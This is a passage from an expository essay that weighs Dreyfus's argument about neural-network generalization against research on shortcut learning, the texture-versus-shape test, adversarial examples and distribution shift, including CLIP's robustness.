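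This happens because cross-entropy, the error measure, keeps falling as the total moves further to the correct side of zero, a distance called the margin. Training tends towards the smallest weights that give a particular margin, and a weight of 0.1 on the first number moves the total as far as a weight of 1 on the second. Training therefore favors the first number, and the model deals with the hundred or so exceptions by memorizing their random numbers.

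Puli and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with loss functions that also penalize margins for being too large. In their example, any model with equal margins on all the training data must use only the perfect cue. The new loss functions also reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks, without anyone having to specify the shortcut.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed a different component, the function that each hidden unit applies to its sum. The usual function contributes to the preference for simple rules. The team used a program to search for the function that worked best on each dataset. For ordinary image classification, a search that started from the usual function found one very close to a function that engineers already use. In tasks with shortcuts, different functions led the networks to rely on different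 features of the pictures.

### The texture-or-shape test

A network could recognize a cat in a photograph by its outline or by its fur. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which the outline and the texture belong to different objects, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They made 1,280 of these hybrids from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 everyday categories, using only source pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly.

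People saw each hybrid for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. The score ignores answers that match neither:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

When images combined one object's shape with another's texture, people chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either one. For networks trained on ImageNet, the figure ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. The networks usually classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

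The team then repainted the ImageNet pictures in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that surface patterns no longer indicated the category, and trained a new ResNet-50 on them. This network had a shape bias of 81%. The architecture could evidently learn to use shape, but ordinary ImageNet pictures hardly require it. A network that could only use nine-by-nine-pixel patches, too small to show most outlines, had the right label among its top five predictions for 70% of ordinary pictures, compared with 10% of repainted ones.

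Larger models trained on more data, with no repainted pictures, later scored much higher. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for a network trained on about four billion images. Models that combine vision with language scored in between. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues asked a range of these models to choose the best description of each hybrid, and the scores ran from about 53% to 74%.

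Gavrikov and colleagues also found that they could move one model's score between 49% and 72% by wording the question to ask about shape or about texture. This had little effect on how often the model named one of the two categories. Dreyfus thought networks would lack the ability to judge similarity in a different respect when the context changes, and the model showed a modest version of this ability. The range was limited, though, and they found it easier to steer models towards texture than towards shape.

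### Whether the networks were using texture

The 2018 result became one of the best-known findings about how networks differ from people. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that the test was unfair to both networks and people. The elephant skin included colour and bits of outline as well as texture. It covered the whole picture, while the cat's shape took up only part of it. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have prompted them to answer by shape.

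They removed one cue at a time instead of making cues compete. They cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the object's overall outline, and used a 6 × 6 grid to break up its parts as well. A filter smoothed away fine texture while keeping edges, and converting the picture to greyscale removed colour. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept. CLIP is a network trained on pictures and their captions.

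| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, rather than texture. The comparison between columns is weaker evidence than it looks, because by the team's own measurements the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in a picture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Accuracy may have fallen further after the shuffle only because the shuffle destroyed more. The comparison between rows avoids this problem, since people and networks saw the same pictures. It shows a large gap between people and a ResNet-50 with basic training.

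Texture can be a sensible cue for some tasks, such as telling farmland from housing in aerial images. When the team trained ResNet-50 networks on aerial and satellite images, smoothing the texture hurt performance far more than it did with everyday photographs.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the original hybrids were hard to recognize. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, people's agreement about which texture a hybrid showed was only 0.29, compared with 0.73 for shape. They also object that a network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same shape bias score as one that names them in 80% and 20%.

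Their replacement uses separate pictures for the two cues, taken from categories that people recognize mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, or mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score on this test, compared with 0.77 on the old one. But because no picture contains both cues, the new test measures how well a network can use each cue alone. A network could use both equally well and still rely on texture when they disagree, which is what the 2018 test was designed to detect.

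"Biased towards texture" may be the wrong description of these networks. But Dreyfus's argument requires only that a network's similarities differ from ours, and both kinds of test showed that the older networks' similarities did. The dispute is a bigger problem for his suggestion that a network with surprising answers is following a different type, because researchers have studied ResNet-50 for years and still disagree about what its type is.

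### Real counterparts of the tank story

Geirhos and colleagues describe a case that Zech and colleagues published in 2018. A network had learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals, but it did surprisingly badly on X-rays from hospitals that were new to it. It had also learned to identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from, using cues such as a metal token that staff at one hospital placed in the picture. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so identifying the hospital helped predict pneumonia.

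A made-up example shows how useful a shortcut can be. Suppose that 60% of the X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, because it treats very ill patients, and only 2% of those from another do. If each hospital supplies half the X-rays, a rule that answers "pneumonia" for every X-ray from the first and "healthy" for every one from the second is right 79% of the time, without using any information about the patients' lungs. The rule would be worthless for X-rays from a third hospital.

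This closely resembles the tank story, with the token in place of the sunshine. But the token reflected a real difference between hospitals in how ill their patients are, whereas the difference in sunshine was an accident of the two days on which the photographs were taken.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reprints the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's recollection of an older case. A friend of his in Italy had trained an early network to tell chorales by Bach from chorales by music students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that the notes in one corner of the page were enough to tell them apart, and his friend confirmed that the network had used them. Minsky told the tank story in the same talk, but he had seen only the chorale case for himself.

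In another popular example, a network that seemed to distinguish wolves from dogs had learned to detect snow. The example is misleading because Ribeiro and colleagues, who trained the network in 2016, made it bad on purpose. They were testing whether people would notice the fault when a program showed them which parts of a picture had determined the answer, and almost everyone did. The experiment is good evidence that such programs can expose a shortcut, but it doesn't show how often networks learn one by accident.

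Language models have learned shortcuts too, such as the word-overlap rule that the HANS sentences exposed. In another case, BERT scored well on a test of reasoning about arguments partly because the word "not" tended to appear in the right answers. Geirhos and colleagues report that BERT's performance fell to chance after researchers removed such cues from the test.

### Rats, students and the blame on the data

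Animals and people take shortcuts as well. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the different paints. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly. In what psychologists call the *blocking effect*, an animal that has learned that a flash of light means food may fail to learn that a second, equally reliable signal also means food. Shah's networks, which used the digits and not the vehicles, behaved in much the same way. Students can also do well on a multiple-choice exam by memorizing a chapter without understanding it.

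These cases show that taking shortcuts does not prove a lack of intelligence, and that having a body does not make a learner adopt the rule its teacher had in mind. Dreyfus could answer that the rats support him, because which cue they found easy depended on a rat's nose and eyes. That is a fair point about why humans and rats differ, but it fits equally well with the view that a cue's availability determines whether a learner uses it. Availability can change without a change of body, as it did when Hermann and colleagues shrank the background of a photograph.

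Another defence of networks is that the training data are to blame. Training on repainted pictures, for instance, made ResNet-50 use shape. This defence is right about many cases, but in the experiment by Puli and colleagues, the error measure was at fault as much as the data. The training data contained a perfect cue and about a hundred examples that contradicted the shortcut, and the model still learned the shortcut.

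Correcting training data is also difficult. Amazon built a tool to rate job applicants from past hiring decisions, and it favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the tool could infer a person's sex from other details, such as the name of a women's college. Geirhos and colleagues add that even very large datasets usually contain shortcuts. Altering images, for example by randomly brightening them, works only if the designer already knows which cue is irrelevant.

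### What becomes of the premises

Shortcuts are strong evidence for Dreyfus's second and third premises, that the examples fit many types and that something else determines which one a network uses. Later research has identified much of what determines this, which Dreyfus could not do: the strength of a cue, the number of steps needed to read it, the function inside each unit and the measure of error.

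His fourth premise, that a network will generalize arbitrarily if its designer leaves the type open, is weaker, because the networks in these experiments were quite predictable. Four architectures all chose the digit over the truck, and a short formula roughly predicts when a network will follow a strong cue over a reliable one. Some remedies also don't tie a network to a single context. The error measures that Puli and colleagues introduced favour no particular cue, yet they helped with both pictures and text. But they rely on the training data to distinguish the intended cue from the shortcut. In the tank photographs the two always agree, so no error measure could identify the one the army wanted.

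Shortcut learning gives little support to the last two premises, that people generalize alike because they have a human brain, body and upbringing, and that networks lack these. A better training procedure raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the most damaging of the shuffled pictures from 28% to 62% without changing its architecture, and CLIP, which has no body, matched people's 76%. But this match only shows that CLIP and people recognize damaged pictures equally often, in just 16 categories, and they may still make different mistakes.

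## Adversarial examples

In the experiments on shortcuts, researchers mostly changed something a person could see, such as the position of a star or the skin of a cat. A network's answer can also change when a person sees no difference. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that a network had correctly labelled a panda and changed its pixels by amounts too small to see. The network labelled the result a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence.

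An altered input of this kind is an adversarial example. If x is the list of numbers that makes up a picture and η is the list of changes, then x + η is an adversarial example when

‖η‖∞ ≤ ε, and the network labels x correctly but x + η incorrectly

The first condition means that no number changes by more than ε. For the panda, ε was 0.007, which matched the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can record.

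Identifying an adversarial example requires deciding which label is incorrect. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that an adversarial example is a mistake rather than a disagreement with people, since otherwise nobody could make one that fools a person. But an altered photograph no longer shows a real scene, so researchers assume that its correct label is the one people gave the original. In practice, then, an adversarial example involves two pictures that people put in the same class and the network does not. Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, accordingly treat it as a striking failure to generalize, and argue that a network deserves to be called "superhuman" only if it also does well on inputs that people consider similar.

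### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a classifier that only multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that such a classifier looks at pictures of 40,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and answers "star" if the total is positive and "moon" if it is negative. Suppose also that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker brightens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.004 and darkens each of the others by 0.004, about one of the 255 steps between black and white. Each change moves the total by only 0.00004, but they all move it the same way:

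40,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 1.6

A picture with a total of −1, a "moon", now has a total of 0.6, a "star". If the attacker had brightened and darkened pixels at random, the changes would mostly have cancelled out, typically moving the total by about 0.008, two hundred times less. A classifier can therefore work well despite random camera noise and still fail when someone deliberately chooses changes of the same size.

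To attack a deep network, the attacker uses the same calculus as in training, but adjusts the pixels instead of the weights, in the direction that raises the error. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% on the altered digits. The changes were visible in this case, but people could still read the digits easily.

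### Rival explanations

The researchers who discovered the effect thought that adversarial examples lay in rare pockets among the possible inputs, where ordinary data almost never fall. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) notes that later work undermined this idea by finding that adversarial examples fill dense regions. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed instead that deep networks behave too much like the linear classifier above. If so, a network's output should change almost linearly as a picture gradually turns into its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this but found more bends along the adversarial path than along a random one.

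Other researchers blamed overfitting, too little training data, or the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, where any boundary between two classes may have to pass close to most pictures. Geometry cannot be the whole explanation, because engineers have built fairly resistant networks with adversarial training. During training, this method alters each picture to fool the network and trains the network to give the altered version the original label. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form of it to cut one network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

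According to most of these accounts, the attacker exploits a defect in the network, and the changes are no more related to gibbons than to pandas.

### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the changes carry information about the second class. They call any number computed from a picture a feature, and write the label y as +1 or −1. A feature f is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every picture. A useful feature that fails this second test is *non-robust*. Whether an animal has ears would be robust, since invisible changes cannot remove the ears. A faint pattern spread over the whole picture could predict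 the label just as well, but an attacker could easily reverse it.

To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, the team ran this experiment:

1. They trained a network normally on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle.
2. They took each training picture, say of a dog, and chose a different label for it, say "frog".
3. They altered the picture slightly until the network labelled it "frog". The limit they set allowed an average change of about two of the 255 brightness steps.
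4. They stored the altered picture with the label "frog". To a person, the new collection looked like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.
5. They trained a new network on this collection alone.
6. They tested it on normal, unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

When the team chose the new labels at random, the new network got 63.3% of the normal test pictures right, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they shifted every label to the next class on the list, so that all the dogs were labeled "frog" and all the frogs were labeled "horse". A network that relied on what people see in these pictures would have learned to label dogs as frogs and would have got every test picture wrong, but the new network got 43.7% right.

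This result is hard to explain if the alterations exploited only accidental faults in the first network. The second network was never trained on a picture that both looked like a frog and was labeled "frog", yet it could often recognize real frogs. The altered pictures of dogs must have contained something that ordinary photographs of frogs also contain. This also helps explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five other architectures on the altered pictures, and the first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned the most from those pictures.

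The experiment does not cover all adversarial examples. As Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them cannot learn to classify normal pictures. These seem to be plain defects. Gabriel Goh found that a little of the visible information leaked into the version with random labels. This cannot explain the harder version, where visible information led to wrong answers.

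Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon", because they arise from features that are fragile only "under a human-selected notion of similarity". This is very close to Dreyfus's second premise, that a surprising answer may show that a network has generalized to a different type, not that it has failed to generalize. The finding also supports the premise better than most shortcuts do, because the team trained a network on these odd features and it then classified thousands of new photographs.

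### Knowledge or artefact

If a network can predict labels from patterns that people cannot see, it may be detecting real information that people miss. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner compares these patterns with Goodman's "grue" and notes that Quine's appeal to evolution does not show that our sense of similarity is the only one that works. Birds with a fourth type of colour receptor see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. Networks predict protein folding better than the earlier models that scientists could understand, and Buckner suggests that they may do so by using similarly inscrutable patterns.

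A useful pattern can also be an artefact, something that the process of observation adds. A lens flare in a photograph is a good guide to where the sun was, though there was no flare in the scene. Buckner used to get visual migraine symptoms whenever he cycled through a certain German forest on a sunny day, probably because of the flickering light. The symptoms were a reliable sign that he was in the forest, though they were not a feature of it. Whether something is an artefact also depends on one's purpose, since the director of a *Star Trek* film deliberately included hundreds of lens flares.

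The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues doesn't show whether the non-robust features are artefacts. The test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs, so a pattern produced by the way people took or processed the pictures could also help a network classify the test photographs. Buckner proposes finding out which design choices produce which features, checking whether very different learning methods find the same ones, and trying to intervene on the features. For example, if changing the pattern in a protein changes how the protein folds, the pattern is not an artefact. Agreement between methods is the weakest of these tests when the methods are all neural networks, because separately trained networks often make the same mistakes.

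Whether the pattern a network tracks is real matters less to Dreyfus's objection than to science. A network that tracks a real pattern people can't see could be an excellent tool for biology and still misread a stop sign with a few stickers on it.

### Whether the same changes affect people

All this assumes that the changes have no effect on people. Elsayed and colleagues were the first to test that assumption thoroughly. They made adversarial examples that fooled ten networks at once, and put a filter in front of each network that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. The changes were fairly large, up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps. Then they showed the pictures to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and asked whether each one was, for instance, a cat or a dog.

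People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on clean ones. With cats and dogs, 29 of 35 people did worse. To check that the changes had not merely spoiled the pictures, the team turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it, which caused fewer mistakes. In another test, people had to label a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, as either "cat" or "dog", and they leaned towards whichever label the attack had aimed at. People with unlimited time still generally saw the original object.

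In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) used another kind of picture, patterns of lines or coloured static that a network labels with high confidence as familiar objects. People who were asked to guess the network's label chose it over a random alternative 74% of the time. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% of people did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the networks, unlike people, don't distinguish what something looks like from what it is. A cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, but if a network must pick a label, its output can't show the difference.

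The 88% figure is the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance, however slightly. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated that by this measure 45% of blindfolded people would also have agreed with the network. On average, people picked the network's label for about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% by guessing, and none of the 335 people picked it for half of the pictures.

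Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own experiments, in which people chose one of four labels for each picture. One picture, which a network had labelled a volcano, contained a glowing orange curve. If the other labels were random, people could choose "volcano" just because volcanoes are orange. That clue didn't help when the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Across ten pictures, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% of the time when they were this well matched. Guessing would give 25%. The network had chosen its label from a thousand options with more than 99% confidence. For patterns of static that the team generated itself, people did no better than chance.

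Neither study tested the barely visible changes that made adversarial examples famous. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, but thought this might reflect the limits of human eyes and computer screens more than how people classify objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that networks also fail when an object's colour or pose changes, even though people easily see such changes and disregard them.

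In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether small changes to images influence people who can look for as long as they like. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, although the photograph showed something else. One version had changes that made networks more likely to answer "cat", and the other had the same changes in mirror image. In three such experiments, each with nearly 400 people, participants chose the version with the unmirrored changes about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. The smallest changes were only 2 of the 255 brightness steps, and larger changes had a larger effect.

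These results are compatible. People respond to some of the same faint patterns as networks, but so weakly that the effect shows up only when they cannot answer from the visible object alone or barely have time to see it. In a network, the faint patterns outweigh the object. So for this part of the phenomenon, the networks' respects of similarity are not wholly alien to people. The main difference is that networks give them far more weight.

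### Pictures that a network cannot tell apart

A network can also respond in the same way to two inputs that look different to people. Researchers call such inputs *model metamers*, after a term from the study of colour. A pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green light are metamers for the human eye because they look the same to us but are physically different. To make a model metamer, researchers adjust a picture until the units in some layer of the network respond to it just as they respond to a different picture.

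Ilyas and colleagues altered a photograph until a network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to a second, unrelated photograph. To people, the altered picture still looked more like the original. The team built a training set of such pictures, giving each the label of the photograph it matched inside the network. A new network trained on this set correctly classified 87.7% of normal test pictures. When the team instead matched the responses of an adversarially trained network, the altered pictures also looked to people like the photographs they were matched to. Ordinary training on those pictures produced a network that withstood some attacks.

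A study of metamers by Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) suggests that many of these confusions are specific to individual networks. The study found that when people could not recognize a network's metamers, other networks usually could not either, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). If all networks shared the same non-human standard of similarity, other networks should have recognized the metamers that people could not.

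### Robust networks in 2026

Networks are still much easier to fool than people. Reznik and colleagues tested four of the best adversarially trained networks for ImageNet. The strongest classified about 79.7% of ordinary pictures correctly, but only 62.3% after an attack that could change each pixel's color values by up to 4 out of 255. The weakest fell from 71.0% to 42.2%. People have not taken this exact test, which has a thousand categories, including obscure dog breeds. But Elsayed and colleagues used changes eight times as large, and people with enough time could generally still see what the pictures showed.

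More training data has improved resistance to adversarial examples only slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 image classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures, and found that resistance grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of pictures. For one family of networks, more data of uncontrolled quality brought very little benefit.

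Reznik and colleagues also tested whether resistant networks classify images as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 realistic pictures. Two of the networks confidently put each picture in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the other people who saw the picture about 86% of the time, but it matched each network's answer only 49% to 51% of the time.

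The networks' average score had to be 50%, because for every picture one of the two networks classified it as the person did and the other did not. But no network did better than the others. In the team's simulation, a network that shared people's categories scored about 86% on the pictures designed to distinguish it from the others.

A search aimed at one network will find faults peculiar to that network. Nobody can run the same search on a person's brain, so people might have similar faults that no one has found. The team therefore also looked at 17 attack-resistant networks that were not used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks that best withstood attacks did not agree with people more often than the others did.

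Much of the vulnerability is therefore specific to each network and reveals little about how it groups ordinary pictures. But the gap of 14 percentage points remains when the pictures were not designed to fool the network being tested, and making networks more resistant does not close it, so it is evidence of a real difference between the similarities that networks and people use. Adversarial training makes a network match one human judgement, that tiny changes to the pixels do not matter. It does not directly train the network on pictures further from the training photographs, where people still largely agree with one another. Dreyfus was right that these networks do not separate kinds of object where people do, though their 67% agreement, on pictures chosen to divide networks like them, is well above the 50% they would reach by guessing.

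## Failures when conditions change

Dreyfus thought a trained network would have most trouble when conditions change. His example was the energy crisis of 1973, when oil producers in the Middle East cut their exports and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Dreyfus did not describe a particular network, but suppose a carmaker had trained one in the 1960s to predict sales of large cars from household income, the season and advertising spending. It would have kept making the same predictions in 1974. Dreyfus argued that a network cannot recognize when what it has learned no longer applies. A person has to notice the failure and supply new training examples, and in a crisis like that of 1973 even that person may not know the right answers.

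A network's failure to notice that conditions have changed is more serious than its lack of an answer that nobody else has either. This failure led Dreyfus to call the learning ability of networks "almost illusory". He saw some hope in reinforcement learning, because new conditions also change the rewards, so a system that is still learning will adapt.

The Dreyfus brothers thought, though, that an expert's intuition also comes from past cases. They wrote that when people face an entirely new situation in a field they know well, they seem to return to explicit reasoning, as beginners do. The networks of 1992 had no comparable method to fall back on.

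### Three kinds of shift

A source of data determines which inputs come up, how common each class is, and which answer is right for each input. Any of these can change between training and use.

In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answer to each of them does not. For example, conservationists use cameras that photograph passing animals automatically. A camera in a new forest takes pictures from a different angle and in different light, but the correct label for a picture of a deer is still "deer".

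In *label shift*, the classes look the same as before but their frequencies change. Suppose half of the training pictures contain a deer, and the network flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Then 90% of the flagged pictures contain a deer. Now suppose the network is used in a forest where only 1% of pictures contain a deer. Out of 1,000 pictures, it flags 9 of the 10 with deer and 99 of the 990 without, so only about 8% of the flagged pictures contain a deer. The network classifies each picture as it did before, and an engineer who knows the new frequency can correct for the change.

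In *concept shift*, the right answer to the same input changes. The carmaker's network might have received the same figures for income, season and advertising in 1974 as in 1968, even though many buyers by then wanted smaller cars. A person with only those figures could not have foreseen the change either.

The designer's choice of inputs determines whether a change counts as concept shift. If the carmaker had included the price of petrol, the network would have received a price far outside its training data. A simple check could have flagged that price, but it would not have shown how many large cars to build.

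Learning theory gives little idea of how much accuracy a network will lose. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give the usual form of guarantee:

|acc(D) − acc(D′)| ≤ d(D, D′)

Here acc(D) is the network's accuracy on the training source, acc(D′) is its accuracy on the new source, and d is a distance between the two. One widely used distance is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. Photographs and pencil sketches have none in common, so accuracy could fall from 100% to zero without violating the guarantee, and only testing can show how far it actually falls.

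### The rebuilt ImageNet test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a second test set for ImageNet, following the steps of its creators as closely as they could. They took pictures from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and gave paid workers the same instructions for checking the labels. The new set has 10,000 pictures, ten for each category.

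The networks scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test pictures than on the original ones, and the best network fell from 83% to 72%. Chance would explain a difference of only about one point. Newer networks lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. This is evidence against the idea that the networks had become fitted to the original pictures because researchers had spent years choosing designs by their scores on them. If they had, the newest networks should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the networks scored almost exactly as they had on the original test.

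*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports that people do about equally well on both sets. The change therefore made little difference to people but set the networks back by about five years of progress, which looks like good evidence for Dreyfus.

But some of the loss may come from the way the test was built and scored. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Engstrom and colleagues that only 3.6 points remain unexplained after correcting for a statistical bias in how the new set was matched to the old one. It also points out that the test accepts only one label per picture, although a photograph may show both a desk and a lamp. In samples that Shankar and colleagues checked by hand, 30.0% of the original pictures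 and 34.4% of the new ones had several valid labels. That difference alone could explain at most 4.4 points, if networks do equally well on each type of picture in both sets. When Anzaku and colleagues let 315 networks give as many answers as a picture had valid labels, the loss shrank substantially.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that, under the usual scoring, 36 networks still did worse on the new pictures than on the original ones, averaging 72% compared with 79%. On one selection of new pictures that other networks had found hard, they scored only 23%, but they scored 45% on the pictures whose labels had passed a human check. A set of pictures chosen because networks get them wrong will also include many that people have mislabelled.

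### Accuracy on the line

The scores in the experiment by Recht and colleagues lie almost on a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in per cent. A network called ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the original test, so the formula predicts 66.7% on the new one. It scored 67.0%.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks under 213 conditions, some artificial, such as added noise, and some natural, such as familiar objects in unusual positions. A network's ordinary accuracy was a good guide to its accuracy under most of the natural changes. Methods that protect networks against artificial changes mostly did not help with natural ones. Adversarial training made networks more consistent from one video frame to the next, but on average they still got fewer of these frames right than ordinary networks did.

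Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and found similar lines relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on satellite images from later years and wildlife camera pictures from new places. On some tests, even simple methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training pictures, fell on the same line as deep networks. Training for longer, or on more pictures from the same source, moved a model along the same line.

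The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence for Dreyfus's objection because very different learners that were equally accurate under ordinary conditions lost about the same amount. This could mean that they all relied on the same wrong similarity, or that the new pictures were harder.

Under some changes in conditions, a network's accuracy on familiar data does not reliably predict its accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues tested networks on slides of breast cancer tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data. In a clear case of underspecification, networks that got 95% right on slides from familiar hospitals got anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% right on slides from the new one.

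### Effective robustness and CLIP

Since better networks usually do better under changed conditions too, a high score there doesn't show that a network is unusually good at coping with change. Taori and colleagues compare a network that falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher score after the change but lost nearly three times as much. To separate the two effects, they defined *effective robustness*:

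ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is a network's ordinary accuracy, acc₂ is its accuracy under the change, and β(acc₁) is the acc₂ that the line for standard networks predicts. On the line that Recht and colleagues found, a network with 76% ordinary accuracy should score 64.2% on the rebuilt test. If it scores 70% instead, its effective robustness is 5.8 points.

In 2020, few image-recognition networks did much better under changed conditions than their accuracy on the standard test predicted. Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural changes, and it did not always help. One network trained on 300 million pictures did slightly worse than predicted.

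*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million pictures from the internet with their captions. CLIP classifies a new picture by comparing it with a short description of each category and picking the closest match, so it can be tested on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labelled pictures. Across seven natural changes, it reduced the gap in accuracy between ordinary and changed conditions by up to 75%. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) describes the largest CLIP model as the first of its kind with robustness comparable to people's, but with some loss of accuracy in ordinary conditions.

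CLIP lost most of its advantage when Radford and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to its features using ImageNet's own training pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under the seven changes fell slightly. Accuracy rose on the rebuilt ImageNet test but fell 4.7 points on art and other renditions and 3.8 points on objects in unusual positions. The new classifier may have learned regularities that hold only in ImageNet, which would illustrate Dreyfus's point. Radford and colleagues considered this explanation but had no confident answer.

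### Where CLIP's advantage came from

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, which Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). To test the role of language, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They then trained one network to match these pictures with their text and another to predict the usual category labels. Both fell roughly on the same line as earlier networks, so captions alone did not make a network more robust. Earlier work had ruled out the number of pictures, since training on a random subset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's gain in robustness came almost entirely from the greater variety of its training pictures.

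Varied training data might help by teaching a network features that also work in unfamiliar conditions, or just by making more conditions familiar. A network trained on much of the internet has processed many sketches, so sketches no longer test it on something new.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP recognizes sketches mainly because it trained on similar pictures. They deleted 8.3 million pictures from a collection of about 200 million, removing every picture that was closer to a test sketch than anything in ImageNet's training set was. A CLIP model trained on the rest got 44.8% of the sketches right, compared with 50.2% for one trained on the full collection. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary pictures, would be expected to get about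 14%, so close copies explain little of CLIP's advantage.

But the team deleted only the pictures closest to the test sketches. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, sketches of cats could stay in the training set, and the model might have combined what it learned from them with what it learned from photographs of dogs. The team also had to use another CLIP network to measure how similar the pictures were. Earlier research had found that its measurements agree well with people's judgements, but the result still depends on a network's measure of similarity.

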